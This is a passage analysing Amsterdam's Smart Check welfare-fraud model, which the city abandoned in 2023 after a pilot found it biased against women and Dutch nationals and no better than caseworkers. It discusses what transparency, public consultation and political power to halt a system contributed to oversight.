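Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot of Smart Check on real applications in 2023, while caseworkers continued to assess applications. The model was again biased, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications with problems. The city abandoned the model that November.

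The Participation Council still opposed the plans after seeing them and getting answers to its questions. One council's opposition can't show how trust changed across the city, but there is no sign that consultation produced the support officials had hoped for.

Amsterdam's openness worked much better as oversight than as a way to raise trust. The city looked for bias in Smart Check, measured it and stopped the project. In Rotterdam, journalists showed the bias after the city had already used its model to choose whom to investigate. Smart Check turned out to be biased and no better than the caseworkers it was meant to improve on, so if consultation had persuaded the council to trust it, that trust would have been misplaced.

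Being able to read the model helped, but a reader could inspect all 15 curves without discovering that the system would wrongly flag more women, because that depends on who applies and what their circumstances are. The city found this out by counting errors in each group. Abandoning the program did not guarantee fair treatment either, because caseworkers can also be biased. The city would need to count their errors in the same way.

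The outcome also depended on Amsterdam's politicians, who chose to act on the results. The Participation Council could only advise against Smart Check, and the pilot began despite its opposition. Another city could publish the same figures, call them promising and continue, unless an overseer had the power to stop it.
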